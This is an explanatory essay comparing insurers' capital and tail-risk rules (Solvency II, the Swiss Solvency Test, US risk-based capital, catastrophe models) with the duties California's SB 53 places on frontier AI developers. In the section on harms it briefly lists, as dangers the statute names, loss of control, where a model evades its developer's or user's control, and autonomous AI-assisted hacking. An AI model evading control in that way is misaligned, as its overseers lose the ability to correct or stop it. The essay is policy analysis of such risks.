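# Should frontier AI developers have to quantify tail risk as insurers do?

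## What insurance law requires and what is asked of AI developers

An insurer in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in two centuries. It must also send its supervisor a written assessment of what could go wrong with its business. Developers of the most capable AI systems work under much lighter rules, even though lawmakers have begun to name those systems as a possible cause of mass deaths and billions of dollars in damage. Several scholars propose borrowing from insurance to measure or control that risk. How far this could work depends on the purpose of insurers' duties.

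### What an insurer's capital does

A policyholder pays the insurer first, and the insurer pays for a burnt house or a lifelong pension later, sometimes decades later. In the meantime, the policyholder has no practical way to check that the money will be there. An insurer can run short if claims exceed what it expected, if it charged too little for the cover, if its investments lose value, or if one hurricane produces thousands of claims in a week. *Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, a question-and-answer sheet in the Alaska legislature's files, lists much the same causes and describes capital as a cushion against them.

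The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators agree on common standards, cites a government count of 176 life and health insurers that became insolvent between 1975 and 1990, four-fifths of them after 1982. According to NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital*, regulators at the time generally required every insurer to hold the same minimum amount of capital, regardless of its size or how risky its business was. The insolvencies led the states to base capital requirements on each insurer's risk.

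Suppose an insurer has assets worth €1,000 million and owes €900 million, mostly for claims it expects to pay. The remaining €100 million is its capital, which EU law calls own funds. If claims exceed expectations by €60 million, the owners bear the loss and the insurer still pays every policyholder. If claims exceed expectations by €130 million, the own funds are gone and policyholders are €30 million short. Because the €900 million already includes expected claims, Article 101 of the EU directive limits the capital requirement for existing business to unexpected losses. The article is reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority.

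The rules therefore concentrate on tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses. They repeatedly use two measures of it. If the same insurer simulates 1,000 versions of next year, it might lose at most €80 million in 995 of them, and €90 million, €110 million, €150 million, €250 million and €900 million in the other five. Its Value-at-Risk (VaR) at 99.5%, the loss it has a 99.5% probability of not exceeding over the year, is €80 million. Its expected shortfall (also called tail Value-at-Risk), the average loss in the worst 0.5% of cases, is €300 million. Real calculations follow the same steps with more simulations. An annex to a Swiss cantonal law, the Canton of Lucerne's *Risikotragendes Kapital*, gives an example in which the insurer simulates 300,000 years and averages the losses in the worst 1,500.

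If the loss in the worst year were ten times larger, at €9,000 million, expected shortfall would rise to €1,920 million, while VaR would stay at €80 million. With own funds of €100 million, the insurer passes a 99.5% VaR test in both versions, although it would fail its policyholders in four of the 1,000 simulated years. The standard allows some failures and doesn't limit how bad they are. That may be reasonable for an ordinary insurer, but it is much less so when the concern is almost entirely about the worst simulated year.

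Regulators also use capital levels to decide when to intervene. FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) explains that when an insurer's capital falls below the required level, the Swiss supervisor can tell it to cut its risks or transfer its policies to another insurer. US regulators intervene in stages, according to NAIC. They leave an insurer alone if its capital is at least 300% of a benchmark amount. They begin to intervene below 200%, first by demanding a plan of action, and must take over the company's management below 70%. These stages are meant to let regulators act while the insurer still has money to pay claims.

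### The European, Swiss and American rules

Solvency II, the EU's insurance regime since 2016, has three pillars, which the Austrian supervisor FMA describes in its guide *The three pillar approach*. The capital pillar requires each insurer to calculate a Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), equal to the 99.5% VaR of its own funds over one year. The insurer may use the regulator's standard formula or an internal model, meaning its own model, approved by the regulator. The governance pillar requires separate functions for risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial work, and an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), a regular written assessment of the insurer's risks and capital needs. According to FMA, this pillar is meant to make the regime cover all relevant risks, including those that cannot be quantified. The disclosure pillar requires reports to the public and to the supervisor.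 According to DNB, the Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor, the supervisor's material includes the ORSA and details too confidential for the public version.

The Swiss Solvency Test rests on the same principles but uses the other measure, expected shortfall. FINMA's *Circular 2017/3 SST* (2016), since replaced, set the standard at the average loss in the worst 1% of cases over one year. The IMF's *Technical Note on Insurance Regulation and Supervision* (2025) reports that the EU has treated the Swiss rules as equivalent to its own since 2016, and that FINMA may impose a capital add-on, which is extra capital for risks that the calculated figure misses.

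In the United States, capital requirements depend more on a formula set by regulators. Insurers apply set factors to items in their accounts, and the result marks the point at which regulators step in. It is not an estimate of the loss in a one-in-200 year. EU insurers must publish a report on their solvency, whereas the NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble*, a draft statement of purpose, describes each company's calculation as confidential and notes that state laws generally restrict insurers from using the results to compare themselves with competitors.

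Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), reports its results under such a regime in its *Financial Condition Report 2025*. It put its average unexpected loss in the worst 1% of years at $19.8 billion. It needed $17.1 billion of capital under the Swiss test and had $42.75 billion, a ratio of 250%. Its four main categories of risk, taken separately, add up to $35.4 billion, but it can subtract $15.7 billion because a bad year for natural catastrophes is unlikely to be the worst year for bonds and life insurance as well. The calculation does not explicitly include operational risk or the risk that the model itself is wrong, which Swiss Re monitors by other means.

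### The AI developers and the harms at issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the term to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

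The legislature's findings mention three dangers. The first is AI-assisted hacking, including attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The second is biological attack, in which a model could give expert-level help to someone who could not otherwise make or release a weapon. The third is loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single such incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Officials have begun to treat at least the hacking danger as a financial matter. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats from a new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026)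 opens its case for an insurance-style exercise with this episode.

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, the capability thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, and how they respond. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. All developers covered by the statute must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The statute prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

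Despite these extensive reporting requirements, a developer can comply without writing down a probability or an expected loss, and without setting aside money to cover the harm. It also doesn't need an outsider to check its work. Developers have to describe how they use third parties, but the bill's sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

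### Three separate duties

Asking whether AI developers should "quantify tail risk as insurers do" combines a duty to estimate rare losses, a duty to report on them and a duty to hold money against them. Insurers have all three, and Solvency II links them closely, but they can be imposed separately. The old American capital minimums made insurers hold money without measuring their risk. California makes AI developers report without requiring a numerical estimate or any capital. Since 2017, the US Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers in the market to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack, but it uses the estimates to inform the government, not to set capital requirements.

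An argument for one of these duties can easily be mistaken for an argument for another. A good case for making developers publish their risk assessments does not support a capital requirement. Similarly, someone who doubts that any company could pay for an engineered pandemic has found a problem with the capital requirement, but may still want the developer to estimate how likely such a pandemic is.

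Carpenter and colleagues want the US government to run the terrorism exercise for AI, in which officials would write a disaster scenario each year and insurers, not developers, would estimate the losses. Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk has capital at stake. The sceptics whom Carpenter and colleagues answer point out that insurance against cyberattacks is still immature after two decades, and they doubt that anyone can price frontier AI risk. On that view, developers should rely on qualitative safeguards, such as security measures and outside testing, because model uncertainty (doubt about whether a risk model has the right structure, parameters and list of possible events) is too great for the estimates to be of much use.

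### What each duty needs in order to work

Where insurers' duties work, they depend on certain conditions. The test for each duty is whether those conditions exist for AI developers, or plausibly could.

To estimate a rare loss, an insurer needs a list of what can go wrong, some evidence of how often it does, and a common unit for adding up the results. Insurers measure losses in money over one year, and EIOPA describes their internal models as statistical tools that use historical data, including each company's own experience. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty starts earlier, with the list, because analysts have not yet imagined many of the harms and so cannot assign them probabilities. The terrorism exercise partly answers this by showing that insurers can estimate the cost of an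 event that has never happened, provided somebody describes it in detail. However, the exercise does not require them to estimate the event's probability, which a figure like a 99.5% VaR also needs.

Risk reports need a regulator that can check them and act on them. FINMA's specialists review every insurer's solvency report each year and intervene at thresholds set in advance. Developers in California already send documents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the statute gives the office no power to order a developer to reduce its risk, and the office has no measure like a solvency ratio whose fall would trigger intervention. Regulatory review still looks like the easiest of the three duties to transfer, since the main gaps are staff and legal authority, which a government can supply without any advance in the science of risk.

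Holding money against a loss works if money can make the loss good and if the loss falls on the firm that holds the money. Both are true of an insurer, which owes its policyholders money under a contract. The worst harms from AI would fall on people who never dealt with the developer, and the developer would lose only what courts made it pay. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, further damage costs it nothing. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Buying insurance shifts the problem to the insurer, whose capital is also limited. Spreading risks, which saves Swiss Re $15.7 billion, may also be hard with AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) favours insurance as a way to govern AI, but warns that many businesses build on the same few models, so a single fault could cause losses across industries at once.

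Capital or insurance might still cover the damage from a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars, but no sum would compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. For harms of that kind, a government could instead set a risk threshold, which is the highest probability of a given harm at which an activity may go ahead. A threshold requires no capital, but it does require an estimate of the probability that is good enough to compare with the threshold.

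## How an insurer's required capital is calculated

Solvency II turns an insurer's risks into a single sum of money, the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Most of the method would work for any company, but some of the choices built into it could leave an AI catastrophe out of the result.

### Valuing the balance sheet

The law behind the regime, the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), requires insurers to value assets at the price informed and willing parties would agree on, and liabilities at the price of transferring them to someone else. An insurer can't mark down its liabilities to reflect the risk that it might default on them, because a failing insurer would then look healthier as its credit got worse.

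Insurers rarely trade their obligations to policyholders, so an insurer has to calculate a price for them. It starts with a best estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of future payments and receipts, discounted to today's money. Another insurer would charge more than this to take over the policies, because it would have to hold capital against them until they ended, and investors expect a return on capital. The insurer therefore adds a risk margin to cover this cost. Suppose a set of policies requires capital of €80 million this year, €50 million next year and €20 million the year after. At 6% a year, the rate the IMF gives for the Swiss version of the margin, the cost is 6% of €150 million, or €9 million before discounting.

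An insurer's own funds consist mainly of its assets minus its liabilities, which come to €100 million for the insurer in the earlier example. EU law ranks own funds by quality in three tiers, depending mainly on whether they can absorb losses at any time and whether policyholders must be paid before the providers of the funds if the insurer closes. More than a third of the funds that count towards the SCR must come from the top tier. A letter of credit or a similar promise of money counts only if the supervisor approves it in advance.

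### From the balance sheet to a one-year loss

The loss in question is the fall in own funds over the next 12 months:

loss = own funds today − own funds in one year

The SCR is the smallest amount that has at least a 99.5% probability of covering this loss. If the SCR is €80 million, an insurer with own funds of €100 million has 125% of the required capital.

A one-year horizon covers more than the payments an insurer makes that year. If pensioners turn out to be living longer than the insurer thought, it pays out only a little more this year, but its best estimate of all future pensions rises immediately, and the whole increase counts as a loss this year. The calculation also includes policies the insurer expects to sell over the next 12 months.

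An insurer with an approved internal model can simulate all its risks together and read the SCR off the resulting distribution. Most Swiss insurers don't do this. According to FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024), only 17 of 131 used their own model for anything other than natural catastrophes.

The EU's standard formula instead splits the risks into modules for life, non-life and health insurance, for markets, and for the default of companies that owe the insurer money. Each module has its own charge, which regulators set to match a 99.5% VaR for that risk alone. For some risks, the insurer calculates the charge by applying a prescribed shock to its balance sheet. If the shock is a 22% fall in share prices, an insurer with €50 million of shares would lose €11 million, so its charge is €11 million. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), which contains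 the detailed rules, bars the insurer from assuming that its managers would act during the shock to limit the damage. If a shock would leave the insurer better off, the charge is zero.

### Adding the risks together

An insurer is unlikely to suffer its worst year in every module at once, so the formula doesn't simply add the charges. It combines them as follows:

SCR = √( Σ Corr(i,j) × SCR(i) × SCR(j) )

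Here SCR(i) is the charge for risk i, Corr(i,j) is the correlation that the rules prescribe between risks i and j, and the sum runs over every pair, including each risk paired with itself. For two risks with charges of 100 and 60 and a correlation of 0.25, the sum is 100² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 60 = 16,600, and its square root is about 129. Simple addition would give 160, so diversification reduces the combined charge by 31. The formula then adds a charge for operational risk (failures of people, systems and procedures) and subtracts an allowance for losses that the insurer can pass on through lower bonuses to policyholders or lower taxes.

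The square-root rule is exact if losses follow a bell curve. It is less reliable if risks that are largely unrelated in normal years produce losses together in a crisis. With a correlation of 0.75, the same two risks would need about 150, and an insurer holding 129 would be 21 short. This would be a serious weakness in a formula for AI, where one flaw in a widely used model could cause several kinds of loss at once.

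### Risks outside the formula

Article 101 of the directive requires the SCR to take account of "all quantifiable risks", but explicitly excludes losses from strategic decisions and damage to reputation. For most business, the formula's charge for operational risk depends on the volume of premiums and liabilities, and is capped at 30% of the combined charge for the other risks. Two insurers of the same size and type can therefore face the same charge even if one has much worse controls. A regulator could set a similar charge for AI developers, based for example on revenue or computing power, without estimating any probabilities, but it would give developers no reason to become safer.

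Risks that nobody can quantify are left mainly to the insurer's written self-assessment and to the supervisor, who may impose a capital add-on. Swiss law also uses scenarios. Under the Swiss government's insurance ordinance, FINMA defines hypothetical events, each with a probability of happening within the year, and every insurer must add its own, including extreme events that affect several kinds of risk at once. If an insurer's model doesn't capture a scenario well enough, the insurer must include that scenario in its required capital as FINMA prescribes. FINMA's survey shows that scenarios made up 7% of the average life insurer's requirement in 2024. Scenarios look like one of the more useful parts of the regime for AI, because a regulator can specify an event that is missing from the historical data, although somebody still has to choose its probability.

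American regulators acknowledge similar gaps. A Missouri statute (reproduced by the legal database CounselStack) says that insurers should hold more capital than the formula requires because the formula leaves some risks "not accounted for or partially measured". According to *Capital Adequacy*, a page by NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, US states introduced their formula for property and casualty insurers in 1994 but added catastrophe and operational risk only in 2017. If regulators took 23 years to add hurricanes, which have a long record, a formula for AI could easily omit the most important risks too.

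### What Value-at-Risk leaves out

A risk can also be included in the calculation without affecting the result. Suppose a company loses $1 billion in each of the worst ten years out of 1,000, and less in all the others. Its 99.5% VaR is $1 billion. Now suppose a catastrophe with an annual probability of 0.3% raises the loss to $100 billion in three of those ten years. The 99.5% VaR is still $1 billion, because it excludes the worst five years. But the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years rises from $1 billion to $30.7 billion, the average of three losses of $100 billion and seven of $1 billion.

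If ordinary losses were spread more smoothly, the catastrophe might raise the VaR somewhat by taking up some of the worst places in the ranking, but the size of the rise still wouldn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe's probability doubled to 0.6%, however, the VaR would jump from $1 billion to $100 billion. A developer under such a rule would gain a great deal by arguing that the probability is 0.4% rather than 0.6%, but nothing by reducing it further.

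The square-root rule makes this worse. Suppose a developer faces two unrelated catastrophes, each with a cost of $100 billion and an annual probability of 0.3%. Each has a 99.5% VaR of zero on its own, so the rule gives a total charge of zero. Yet the chance that at least one happens is about 0.6%, so the true 99.5% VaR is $100 billion. Dividing the danger from AI into enough separate scenarios could therefore reduce the capital requirement to zero. Simulating all the risks together avoids this particular error. So does adding up expected shortfalls, because their sum is never less than the expected shortfall of the combined risk.

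Switzerland's revised ordinance, in force since 1 January 2024 according to FINMA (2024), still sets required capital at the expected shortfall of the one-year change in an insurer's capital. In its latest results, Swiss Re still takes the average over the worst 1% of years. An EU insurer may also build an internal model around expected shortfall, but the model only has to protect policyholders as well as a 99.5% VaR would.

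For ordinary risks, the choice between VaR and expected shortfall makes little difference. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99.5% VaR is 2.58 standard deviations above the average loss and the 99% expected shortfall is 2.67. The two measures differ much more when most of the danger lies in a few very rare and very bad outcomes, which is how many people see the danger from AI. Expected shortfall therefore seems clearly the better choice for AI developers.

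Expected shortfall requires a better estimate of the catastrophe's probability than VaR does. In the example, each additional 0.1 percentage points of probability adds about $10 billion to the expected shortfall. If analysts could only place the probability between 0.03% and 0.3%, the catastrophe would add anywhere from $3 billion to $30 billion. The VaR would be the same across that range, but only because it leaves out the catastrophe.

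### When an insurer falls short

The figure is of little use unless somebody can act on it. A 1996 actuarial paper, also titled *Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, pointed out that the American formula needed laws letting regulators step in when an insurer was in distress. The EU, Switzerland and the US states all have such laws, with consequences that grow more severe as capital falls.

| Regime | Capital falls below | What follows |
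|---|---|---|
| EU | The SCR | The insurer has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore its capital |
| EU | The Minimum Capital Requirement | The insurer has one month to submit a short-term plan, and loses its authorisation if it cannot get back above the minimum within three months |
| Switzerland | 100% of required capital | The insurer has two months to submit a plan, which should restore its capital within 24 months of approval |
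| Switzerland | 33% of required capital | The insurer stops selling policies and winds down, unless it can show immediate measures that would quickly lift it out of this zone |
| US states | 200% of the benchmark | The insurer submits a plan to raise capital or cut risk |
| US states | 150% of the benchmark | The regulator takes a direct part in developing the plan |
| US states | 100% of the benchmark | The regulator may take control of the insurer |
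| US states | 70% of the benchmark | The regulator must take control of the insurer |

The Minimum Capital Requirement is the lower of the EU's two capital requirements for insurers. It is based on an 85% VaR, roughly the loss that an insurer would exceed in one year out of seven, and must be between 25% and 45% of the SCR. For an insurer with an SCR of €80 million, it lies between €20 million and €36 million. The directive requires the calculation to be simple enough to audit, so insurers use quantities such as premiums and liabilities. The EU thus attaches its harshest penalty to a fairly simple figure, although the 25% and 45% limits link it to the more complicated SCR. A regulator of AI developers might do well to similarly reserve its strongest powers for breaches that are easy to verify.

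The NAIC's formula for the US benchmark, like the EU's, allows for diversification. Regulators also consider an insurer's trend. Under Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Company Action Level Event* (2025), a life or health insurer with capital between 200% and 300% of the benchmark is treated as breaching the 200% level if its trend is negative.

The IMF found that a Swiss insurer can delay a FINMA decision by appealing, unless FINMA justifies carrying it out immediately. It also found that FINMA cannot impose fines, and it recommended changing both.

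A deeper problem with using such a system for AI is that it works best when an insurer loses money over months or years, so that its capital ratio falls before policyholders get hurt. An AI developer's finances could be at their strongest the day before a catastrophe, so regulators would need to base their interventions on something else, such as safety test results or a rise in the estimated risk.

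### Changes from 2027

The EU is due to change its formula on 30 January 2027, when detailed rules that the Commission published on 18 February 2026 start to apply, according to the law firm Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The risk margin will shrink for long-lasting policies, and the formula will use a lower correlation between falling interest rates and losses on riskier bonds. In the explanatory memorandum of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), the Commission describes both changes as capital relief and hopes that insurers will put the money into productive investments. EIOPA (2026) describes another change that will let some insurers assume more diversification between their portfolios.

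American regulators may be moving in the opposite direction. Forvis Mazars' *May 2025 NAIC Related Activity* (2025), a consultancy's summary of regulators' meetings, reports that actuaries were preparing a new diversification calculation for life insurers that would probably raise their total requirement. These changes don't mean that European insurers have become safer or American ones more dangerous. Correlations for extreme years are hard to measure, so officials can choose them partly for economic reasons. Officials who wanted their country to lead in AI would be tempted to do the same.

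Some of the European changes correct errors. The standard formula's interest-rate scenario will allow for rates that fall below zero, or that fall further when they are already negative. The Commission cites 2016 to 2019, when yields were very low, as the kind of period the old rules handled badly. The correction will come more than ten years after that period began. The Commission is also updating the figures for natural catastrophes to reflect recent disasters and new research on climate change. A standard formula for AI would have to change much faster, because a developer's risks can change with each new model.

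### The four inputs

To calculate a capital requirement of this kind, a regulator needs a loss variable, a horizon, a confidence level and a probability distribution. For EU insurers, the loss variable is the fall in own funds. The fall in an AI developer's own funds would be a poor measure of the harm it could do to others.

A legislature can set the horizon and the confidence level by law, but these choices can determine the whole result. In the example, the $100 billion catastrophe, with an annual probability of 0.3%, does not affect the one-year 99.5% VaR. Over ten years, if the annual risk stays the same, the probability of at least one such catastrophe is about 3%, so the 99.5% VaR is at least $100 billion. Raising the confidence level to 99.8% over one year would also bring the figure to $100 billion. Insurers' settings of one year and 99.5% suit companies that can usually rebuild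 their capital after a bad year, but there is no obvious reason to use them for irreversible harms.

A legislature cannot settle the distribution in the same way, because whether the annual probability is 0.03%, 0.3% or 3% is a question of fact. Insurers have had to find ways to answer such questions for disasters they have rarely or never seen.

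## How insurers estimate losses they have rarely or never seen

A long run without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, independent of other years. The chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is about 3/n. After 30 years without a disaster, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the annual probability is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.5%, the level behind the EU's capital requirement, the insurer would need about 600 years without a disaster.

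Insurers can sometimes collect enough data sooner by pooling experience from similar places. Twenty similar towns that are far apart provide 600 town-years of data in three decades. But pooling is unreliable if one event can hit all the towns or if the risk changes during that period. Both problems would arise with frontier AI developers, which build similar systems and replace them within months. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would not rule out an annual probability of 25%.

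For everyday risks, insurers predict future claims from past ones. The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office explains in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) that there have been too few terrorism losses for this to work, so insurers have to model the losses instead. Insurers had already had to do the same for hurricanes.

### How a catastrophe model works

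Insurers paid $1.6 billion in catastrophe claims in 1984, but *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986) cited research suggesting that a single year could cost them more than $16 billion. No insurer could have estimated a loss of that size by averaging its own past claims. Karen Clark, who wrote the paper, started the first catastrophe-modelling firm in 1987.

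A catastrophe model estimates losses in steps. For hurricanes, the modeller first creates a large catalogue of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and an annual probability. Many of these storms have never happened, but they are consistent with physics and with the storms on record. For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured building. It then applies a damage curve, which gives the share of a building's value that a given wind speed destroys. Finally, it applies the terms of the policies. If a storm destroys 20% of a house worth €300,000, the damage is €60,000, and an insurer whose policy has a €10,000 deductible pays €50,000. The insurer's loss from that storm is the sum of these payments across all the buildings it insures.

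Repeating this for every storm produces a loss curve, which shows how likely the insurer is to lose at least a given amount in a year. A real catalogue contains thousands of storms, but three are enough to show the method.

| Simulated storm | Annual probability | Insurer's loss | Annual probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hit on the main city | 0.2% | €600 million | 0.2% |
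| Hit on a smaller city | 0.8% | €200 million | About 1% |
| Hit on a thinly populated coast | 4% | €50 million | About 5% |

The insurer's 1-in-20 loss is €50 million, its 1-in-100 loss is €200 million and its 1-in-500 loss is €600 million. If it had relied on 30 years of its own claims, there would have been a 74% chance that they included no loss of €200 million or more.

The method helps because it divides a question without data into smaller questions, some of which have plenty of data. Insurers can know what strong winds do to a tiled roof even if no hurricane has ever destroyed the main city. The annual probabilities are harder to check, and they strongly affect a 99.5% VaR, which can jump when one of them passes 0.5%.

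### Hurricane Andrew and a flood without a model

Before 1992, the usual advice to actuaries was to measure severe wind losses over about 30 years. That period was misleadingly calm in southern Florida. Keykhah puts the cost of the region's last major windstorm before 1992, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, at about $3 billion in 1992 dollars. The first hurricane model showed that a storm could cost insurers up to $60 billion, but Clark told the trade magazine Business Insurance that people thought the worst case was about $7 billion and didn't believe the model.

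Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Clark's firm ran the storm through its model and faxed its clients an estimate of $13 billion, more than three times the previous record for a hurricane. According to Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022), one client bet her five pounds that the cost would not exceed $6 billion. The final figure was about $15.5 billion. Verisk, which now owns the firm, reports in *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew* that 11 insurers became insolvent as a result.

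*Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992), written a few months after the storm, argued that Andrew was not a freak event and that worse could happen. Its winds were about as strong as those of Hurricane Hugo, which had caused the previous record loss of $4 billion in South Carolina three years earlier. But Andrew hit a county with more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. Florida's coastal population had grown rapidly during two decades with few hurricanes, so past claims reflected a much smaller population.

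Andrew is good evidence against relying on past losses alone, but it only partly supports the model. Clark's firm made its estimate after the storm came ashore, when it knew the path and wind speed. The estimate, which was about 16% too low, therefore tested how well the model converted wind into damage and damage into claims. It did not test the probability the model gave to a storm like Andrew, which a single storm could hardly do.

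Insurers' estimates can also leave out a disaster because nobody has modelled it. In 2011, floods in Thailand cost insurers more than $10 billion, much of it at industrial estates near Bangkok, and the main modelling firms had no flood model for the country. An insurer that added up its modelled losses would have counted Thai flooding as zero. Such omissions are especially worrying for AI, because the final estimate doesn't show that a risk is missing.

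### Extending the curve beyond the data

Insurers often have enough data to estimate a 1-in-20 loss but not a 1-in-200 loss, so they extend the curve mathematically. A common choice for large losses is the Pareto distribution:

probability that the loss exceeds x = (c / x)^a

Here c sets the scale and a, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rare. The 1-in-200 loss is 10^(1/a) times the 1-in-20 loss, which is about 3.2 times if a is 2 and 10 times if a is 1. An insurer with a 1-in-20 loss of €50 million would therefore need to prepare for about €160 million in the first case and €500 million in the second.

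The insurer has to estimate a from its largest losses, and there are never many of those. Suppose it has 20 and its estimate of a is 1.5, which means a multiplier of 4.6. With the standard estimator, the 95% range for a is roughly 0.8 to 2.2, so the multiplier could be anything from about 3 to more than 15. Two competent actuaries could defend very different capital requirements from the same claims, one several times the other.

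Expected shortfall is even more sensitive to the tail index a. For a Pareto tail it equals the VaR multiplied by a/(a − 1), so it is twice the VaR if a is 2, and 11 times the VaR if a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, it is infinite. In practice an insurer's policy limits cap its losses, which keeps the figure finite. No contract caps the harm that an AI system could do to third parties, so a developer's expected shortfall might depend mostly on the maximum loss the modeller assumes, and a single figure would look much more precise than it is.

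Tails this heavy appear in current models of cyber risk. The Federal Insurance Office ran 10,000 simulations of ransomware attacks through an email provider, using a portfolio based on the cyber policies of 23 small insurers. The 1-in-20 loss was $51.6 million and the 1-in-1,000 loss was over $1.7 billion, about 33 times as much. A Pareto tail with an index of about 1.1 would grow by the same factor. There is no 1,000-year record of ransomware attacks against which to check the larger figure.

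### What one large event does to the estimate

When the data are this thin, a single new event can change the estimate considerably. *Reevaluation of the capital charge in insurance after a large shock* (Borel-Mathurin, Loisel and Segers, 2017) cites earlier research on French storms in which adding one storm to the data cut that storm's estimated return period from 150 years to 90. Its estimated annual probability rose from 0.67% to 1.1%. The estimate changed because the earlier record happened to lack a storm of that size, not because French weather had become more dangerous.

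The paper calculates how large this error tends to be. Suppose an insurer estimates the probability that a loss will exceed some high level by counting how often that has happened before. If its data cover a period long enough to expect one such loss, an estimate made just before a record-breaking loss will be 63% too low on average. With ten expected losses, the average error falls to 10%. The amount of capital can also change a lot. If an insurer fits a Pareto tail with an index of 1 to its 20 largest losses, including the new record roughly doubles the estimated 1-in-200 loss.

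A single event can both reduce such an insurer's own funds and show that its capital requirement was too low. Suppose it has own funds of €100 million and a requirement of €80 million, and then loses €30 million. Its remaining €70 million is 88% of the old requirement. If the event also shows that the requirement should have been €120 million, the ratio is only 58%. Borel-Mathurin and colleagues show that a catastrophe can raise the requirement in this way, and recommend that insurers recalculate it in stress tests where the change matters. European supervisors had regarded it as prudent to leave the requirement unchanged in these tests, because some losses reduce it. After a fall in share prices, for example, an insurer has less to lose the next time.

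A capital rule for AI developers would probably work the same way. The requirement would be lowest before the first serious incident, when the money would be most useful, and would jump afterwards, when the developer might be least able to raise capital. A regulator could reduce the jump by setting the initial requirement deliberately high, but would have to defend that figure without an incident as evidence.

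### Expert judgement and allowances for missing events

When insurers lack data, they ask experts. The European Commission's detailed rules for Solvency II allow this, but insurers must base their assumptions on the expertise of people with relevant knowledge and experience of the risk. They must also tell those who use an assumption how reliable it is and what its limits are. EIOPA's guidelines add that insurers should document how they reach their assumptions and have senior managers approve them, or the board for the most important ones. Regulators also expect insurers to test the assumptions as part of validating an internal model.

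These rules make it possible to find out who chose a number and why, but they do much less to make the number accurate. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can improve over hundreds of forecasts. If an expert gives a new kind of catastrophe a 1-in-200 chance, there probably won't be enough evidence during the expert's career to tell whether 1 in 50 would have been a better estimate.

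Insurers commonly use judgement to allow for what actuaries call "events not in data", because their best estimates must cover kinds of claims they have never seen. Suppose a liability insurer has paid an average of €50 million a year, and its experts see a 1% annual chance of a new wave of claims, like those over asbestos, costing €400 million. The insurer adds 1% of €400 million, or €4 million, to its expected claims. If the experts had said 0.4%, it would add €1.6 million. The difference hardly affects the price of the insurance, but it can determine whether a 99.5% VaR includes the €400 million at all, so judgement that is good enough for setting premiums may be far too rough for setting capital.

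Clark told Insurance Journal that reinsurers had grown sceptical of catastrophe models after years of relying on them too much, and had begun to apply crude multiples to the results. A reinsurer that adds, say, 30% to every modelled loss will hold more capital, which may well be wise, but it won't know any more about which losses its model has missed. It also adds the same percentage for an insurer with a good model as for one with a bad model.

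### Disasters written by someone else

A regulator can describe one disaster and ask insurers what it would cost them, without asking for the probability of every possible loss. Lloyd's of London, a market in which separately capitalised groups called syndicates sell insurance, does this every year. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describes these scenarios as mandatory stress tests for each syndicate and the whole market. Every syndicate must report its estimated losses from a compulsory set of events that would affect most of the market.

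Lloyd's also uses the scenarios to limit how much risk a syndicate can take. Under its guidelines (Lloyd's, 2026), a syndicate with an internal model should not lose more than 80% of the sum of its capital and forecast profit in any prescribed scenario before reinsurance, or more than 30% after it. If these total £220 million, the limits are £176 million and £66 million. A syndicate that exceeds them can sell less cover in the affected area or buy more reinsurance.

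This limit works without anyone stating a probability, which makes it attractive for AI. A regulator could require a developer to show that it could survive, and pay for, a specified cyberattack. However, whoever writes the list of scenarios still has to decide which disasters are realistic enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. The list also has to be updated regularly. Lloyd's has been rewriting its cyber scenarios, with draft returns due in April 2026, according to the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's underwriting firms. The association also noted that some scenarios, particularly a UK flood, are hard to run in a leading commercial model.

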